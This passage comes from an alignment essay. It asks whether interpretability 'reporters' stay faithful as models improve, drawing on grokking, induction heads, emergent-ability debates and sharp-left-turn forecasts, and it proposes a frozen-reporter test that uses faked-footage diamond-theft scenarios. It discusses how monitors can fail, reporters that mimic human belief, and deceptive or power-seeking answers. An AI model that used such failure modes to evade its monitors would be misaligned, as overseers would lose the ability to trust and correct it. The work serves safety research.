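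This comparison is a weak test for reporters. Many of the advances make training cheaper or more stable, which gives no reason to expect a model to reorganize its concepts. A method can also transfer to new models even when a particular reporter doesn't. Developers can run the label-free search on each new model, but Farquhar and colleagues showed that it may find a character's opinion instead of the truth. Such a method could work equally well on every generation of models without ever producing a reliable direct translator.

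### Human wishes and autonomous learning

Beren Millidge argued the opposite in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). As Byrnes summarizes the argument, knowing what people want is usually easier than knowing how to achieve it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a new plague can still be against making one. If a model learns human preferences at all, it can therefore apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do, and it can ask when unsure.

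The argument may apply to honesty. People can want a true answer to a question without being able to work it out, and a model might learn this preference from easy questions and apply it to hard ones. But learning that the owner wants the truth isn't enough for a reporter to identify which of the predictor's variables represents the diamond. Similarly, the owner's opposition to theft helps her judge a plan only if she knows that the plan involves theft. Human preferences can guide a model in an unfamiliar situation only if a person or the model correctly recognizes what is happening.

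Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by asking how independently the AI learns. Scientific progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them indefinitely. He thinks Pope concentrates on how ideas are generated and passed on, and neglects the rest. An AI that could do all of this alone would keep creating new options and concepts for itself, and would have to apply its old motives to situations its training never included. Around the start of 2025, he judged that publicly available models could not yet do this to any significant degree, so people had to do the parts the models could not.

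Millidge's argument is much more persuasive if people take part in every round. Whenever the AI and its human partners find a new way of thinking about a problem, the people can say what they want in light of it. They could also update a reporter then, using labeled examples that involve the new concept, while people still understand it. Byrnes doubts that developers will keep working this way. Once an AI can make progress by itself, waiting for people would slow it down, and he expects somebody to build one that works without them.

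Byrnes illustrates the autonomous case with a story about Ev, a demigod who designed humans 100,000 years ago. She gave them drives that led to high genetic fitness in Africa at that time, left them alone, and came back to find ice cream, birth control and video games. Byrnes prefers this to the usual analogy because Ev designs a learning system and its rewards, as AI developers do. Whether she would be pleased depends on what she wanted, but many of the details would surprise her.

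Developers can watch more closely than Ev did. Byrnes counts interpretability tools among their advantages, for testing before deployment and supervision afterwards, but he is still mostly pessimistic. The AI would go through repeated changes of ontology, and there is no historical precedent for keeping a motive intact through all of them. A reporter would have to keep working through the same changes to be useful for supervision. So developers can't cite interpretability as the reason an autonomous system will stay safe unless they have another reason to think their reporters will keep working.

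## Whether capability jumps are sudden and whether failure would show first

A track record would be one reason to trust a reporter. If models become more capable gradually, developers can test the reporter on every new version, and will probably see it start to fail while the model is still too weak for the failure to do much harm. After a sudden jump, though, the first failure may come when the model is already strong enough for it to do serious harm.

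"Gradually" can describe changes in a score on one benchmark, in broad capability (performance across many kinds of task), or in the internal mechanism (the computation by which a network reaches its answers). Any of these can change smoothly while another jumps. Developers mostly measure scores, but a reporter reads the network's internals, so changes in the mechanism matter most for its faithfulness.

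### A jump in scores after a gradual change inside

In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples early and learns to solve new ones only much later. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail how one small network does this. The network learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got the training pairs right, but it did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent.

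The finished network treats numbers as angles. It turns a and b into angles, adds them, and scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high, so the network adds up the cosines for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores 1 on all five.

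Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how far earlier versions of the network relied on it. They removed those five frequencies from the output and checked how much worse the network did on its training pairs. A network that had memorized the pairs would hardly suffer, while one that used the algorithm would do much worse. Training went through three phases:

1. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorized the training pairs.
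2. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, it moved smoothly from memory to the algorithm. Its performance on the training pairs and on new pairs hardly changed.
3. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay, a part of the training procedure that shrinks weights, removed the memorized answers. Performance on new pairs suddenly improved.

For 8,000 epochs, the network was replacing its mechanism while its scores stayed flat, so the new mechanism was already in place when the scores jumped. A reporter that had learned to read the memorized answers might have passed every test until the cleanup removed those answers.

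The network also switches between two methods of answering the same questions, much like the predictor in ARC's counterexample. Researchers can tell how far the switch has gone, which would make it easier to test updating a reporter at every step. But the network is very simple, and it doesn't grok without weight decay or something similar. With enough training data, the delay before it solves new pairs disappears. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that nobody has shown that the numerical findings carry over to the training of large language models.

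### Mechanisms that form abruptly

Larger changes can happen inside language models with little effect on their overall performance. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which are components that complete repeated patterns. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head uses the earlier "cat sat" to make "sat" more likely as the next word. It relies on a component in an earlier layer that gives each word's position information about the word before it.

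Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model learns from the text in front of it by subtracting its loss on the 50th token of a passage from its loss on the 500th. In every model with more than one layer, this measure improved sharply in a short window early in training, just as induction heads formed. Barez and colleagues put the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The overall training loss showed only a small bump.

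When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, the improvement came earlier and also appeared in one-layer models, which otherwise never show it. This is good evidence that the heads cause the improvement in small models, but the evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

Even this change looks less abrupt when examined closely. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained models on synthetic data while holding chosen activations fixed, and found three smaller circuits that have to work together before an induction head forms. According to Barez and colleagues, many heads in such experiments develop gradually, and their combined effect produces the sharp transition.

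The timing of a capability jump can be predictable. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analyzed a simplified transformer and found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. Nobody has a theory like this for the concepts that would matter to a SmartVault predictor.

A mechanism can also keep changing after the ability it supports has settled. Barez and colleagues describe algorithms that persist while the components implementing them change, and induction heads that later take on a different function. They warn that an explanation checked on one checkpoint may not hold on the next, and that probes degrade when researchers move them between checkpoints. The submodel probe of Liu and colleagues, however, degraded little.

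### How much depends on the metric

In *Emergent abilities of large language models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They said nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

Suppose an answer consists of 20 tokens and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. If researchers count only completely correct answers, accuracy is q²⁰. They could instead measure the log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is 20 × ln q:

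| Chance of getting each token right | Accuracy on whole answers | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% | −4.46 |
| 0.90 | 12.2% | −2.11 |
| 0.95 | 35.8% | −1.03 |
| 0.99 | 81.8% | −0.20 |

The model improves steadily at predicting tokens, but anyone who looks only at accuracy will see an ability come almost from nowhere.

The jump still matters. If the 20 tokens are the steps of a plan to fool the vault's camera, the owner has little to fear from a system that succeeds 1 per cent of the time and a lot to fear from one that succeeds 82 per cent. The smooth measure is useful because she could use it to notice the danger earlier.

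The choice of metric also can't explain every case. Barez and colleagues cite sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in networks' internals. They report that in 2026 Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped training examples whose loss changed in similar ways, and found concepts that a model had learned abruptly without any visible effect on the overall loss. We would expect this if a model learns many separate skills at different times. If it learned 1,000 skills, each one suddenly, each would raise its average score by only 0.1 points.

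Developers could use a method like that to find out which kinds of question a model had just learned to answer. An older reporter most needs testing on those questions.

### What scores can say about a reporter

Broad capability can look smooth while single abilities jump. Barez and colleagues describe how language models' average loss falls steadily while their performance on individual tasks can change sharply, both during training and from one model size to the next.

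For someone maintaining a reporter, an average over many benchmarks mainly describes the size of an upgrade. It can't show whether the new model still represents diamonds the way the old one did, and two upgrades that raise the average equally could change a network's concepts by very different amounts.

A jump on a single benchmark suggests where to check a reporter. Suppose a model solves almost none of a set of puzzles with hidden rules, and its successor solves most of them. The successor probably represents facts about the rules that the old model did not, and the old model produced almost no successful attempts on which developers could fit or test a reporter. The old reporter might read the new facts correctly, but its past results are little evidence either way. Developers could test it on rules that the puzzles' designers know but an onlooker would get wrong.

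### Whether there would be a warning

The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry lists a post in which Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argue that developers may be able to see such a turn coming.

Perez and Nanda point to seven tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, on which accuracy rose sharply at a certain model size. The log-likelihood of the correct answers had been rising smoothly, even in models that still failed the tasks. They therefore suggest measuring the likelihood that today's models assign to deceptive or power-seeking answers. If that likelihood keeps rising with model size, developers should expect the behavior to appear eventually, though they won't know when.

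One reader objected that this evidence covers only tasks on which accuracy did jump. If the curves for other tasks are just as smooth, smoothness can't be used to predict which abilities are about to appear. Another noted that larger models get better at producing any coherent text, so a deceptive answer may become more likely only because it is coherent. Comparing it with an equally coherent honest answer would partly address this.

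Christiano was more sympathetic, and thought the smooth curves probably reflected gradual changes inside the models. He was willing to predict that someone who saw only the small models' results could forecast how the large ones would do. If a capability took people by surprise, he expected them to find afterwards that they had been measuring the wrong thing. He has also argued that models constantly change how they represent information, which gives researchers many chances to study such changes before they are dangerous. Anyone who expects the important change to happen only once, and only near catastrophe, needs to explain why it would happen then.

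Some evidence suggests that people can make such forecasts. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task, which makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data and extrapolated to models without fine-tuning. On four standard benchmarks, they could sometimes predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. That would be useful for a modest upgrade, but developers sometimes make much larger ones.

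Methods for predicting a jump from a network's internals are less developed. Barez and colleagues describe models that formed attention patterns following syntax before they did well on a grammar test, and others that formed circuits for recalling facts before their recall improved. But nearly all such findings came from analysis done after training had finished. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to measure, and they say they have no general way to predict when a jump will come.

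Soares doesn't expect much warning. Some people told him they would change their minds if training a language model to answer ethical questions turned out to be strangely difficult. He replied, "my model does not predict that we get all that much more advance evidence".

If he is right, good results from today's reporters should hardly reassure anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his view gives a reporter a 90 per cent chance of surviving each ordinary release, and that a more optimistic view gives it 95 per cent. Someone who starts out undecided between them and then sees five successes should still give Soares's view a probability of about 43 per cent:

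(0.90 / 0.95)⁵ ≈ 0.76, and 0.76 / (1 + 0.76) ≈ 0.43

This makes his view hard to test before the event, which is a weakness but doesn't make it false. People who hold it could help by naming a result in current models that would surprise them.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes gives a more specific reason to discount the record so far. He identifies the turn with the arrival of open-ended autonomous learning, which he treats as a source of progress separate from making models larger. If so, years of smooth scaling would be weak evidence about the turn. But he does not think the transition has to happen overnight, so there might be time to test reporters during it.

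ARC's fear that a method might fail soon after models reach human level was also about timing. Adam Jermyn argues in *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens* that if the first turn comes in weak models, researchers can study what goes wrong, but if it comes near human level, they may not get that chance. He suggests putting weak models in environments that encourage alignment failures. For reporters, the equivalent would be deliberately making a small model reorganize its concepts and observing what a probe does.

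### Freezing a reporter between releases

A direct test would be to train a reporter on one model, freeze it, and score it on the successor without retraining. The test would have to use questions where human belief differs from the truth, because a human simulator can answer all other questions correctly.

Researchers could build these facts into a simulated vault by creating pairs of runs with identical footage of a diamond on its pedestal. In one run the diamond is there, and in the other a thief has taken it and faked the picture. The runs differ only in actions too complicated for a viewer to interpret. A human simulator has to give the same answer to both, so it gets exactly half the answers right, while a direct translator can get them all right if the predictor knows what happened.

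To check that it does know, researchers could ask the predictor to forecast what the camera would show if someone restored the true picture. If it forecasts an empty pedestal, it knows about the theft. The test would then run as follows:

1. Fit a reporter on the first model, using only ordinary runs that people can label. Confirm that it also gets the pairs right. If it doesn't, it was never faithful and there is nothing to preserve.
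2. Freeze its weights, the layer it reads and the cutoff between "yes" and "no".
3. Score it on the successor, using new pairs that neither model nor the reporter saw in training. Some should involve kinds of tampering that only the successor understands.
4. Fit a fresh reporter on the successor with the true labels for some of the pairs, and score it on the rest.
5. Repeat this over several releases, both with the original reporter and with a new one frozen at each release.

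The test is simplest when each model is trained starting from the previous model's weights. If developers train the successor from scratch, they also need a map from its activations to the old model's. They should fit the map without truth labels and keep it linear, since a flexible map could compute the answers itself.

Assuming that the successor knows about the thefts, the main results would mean roughly this:

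| Frozen reporter, ordinary runs | Frozen reporter, pairs | Fresh reporter, pairs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The reporter reads a belief that survived the upgrade |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | The belief moved |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | The reporter gives the viewer's answer, at least for this kind of tampering |
| Pass or fail | Fail | Fail | The successor stores the belief in a form that this kind of reporter can't read |

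If the reporter gave the viewer's answer, more training on human labels wouldn't fix it. The failure would support Soares's conclusion that reporters fail as models improve. But if it appeared between two ordinary releases, it would also be the kind of early evidence he didn't expect to get.

Researchers should record the reporter's probabilities as well as its answers, for the reason Perez and Nanda give. Suppose the average probability it assigns to the truth on the faked runs is 0.95 for the first model, then 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55 for the next three. With a cutoff of 0.5, the reporter might still get most of the runs right, but it is clearly heading for failure.

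A pass would rule out a pure human simulator for the kinds of tampering in the test, but it would be weaker evidence about the next release. If a reporter passes on five releases and the next is drawn at random from the same pool, developers can be 95 per cent confident only that the reporter's chance of failing on it is below about 45 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). After ten passes, that upper bound falls to about 26 per cent.

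The next release may also change more than earlier ones did. Suppose that each release rotates the truth direction by 10 degrees and changes nothing else. By the cosine rule used earlier for Tsatsos's probes, a reporter frozen on the previous release keeps 98 per cent of the separation between true and false statements, and passes every time. If all the rotations turn the same way in the same plane, the original reporter keeps 87 per cent after three releases, 50 per cent after six and nothing after nine. A single release with as much change as those nine would leave a reporter with no separation, even if it had passed every test between neighboring releases.

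If the rotations are in unrelated directions, the original reporter still keeps about 87 per cent after nine releases. Testing that reporter alongside the newer ones would show which pattern a family of models follows, and would give developers a rough idea of how large a step the reporter would still work after. They could extrapolate to a larger step only if it was more of the same kind of change. A new mode of prediction, or a month in which the model learned by itself between updates, could break the reporter even if the old truth direction had not moved.
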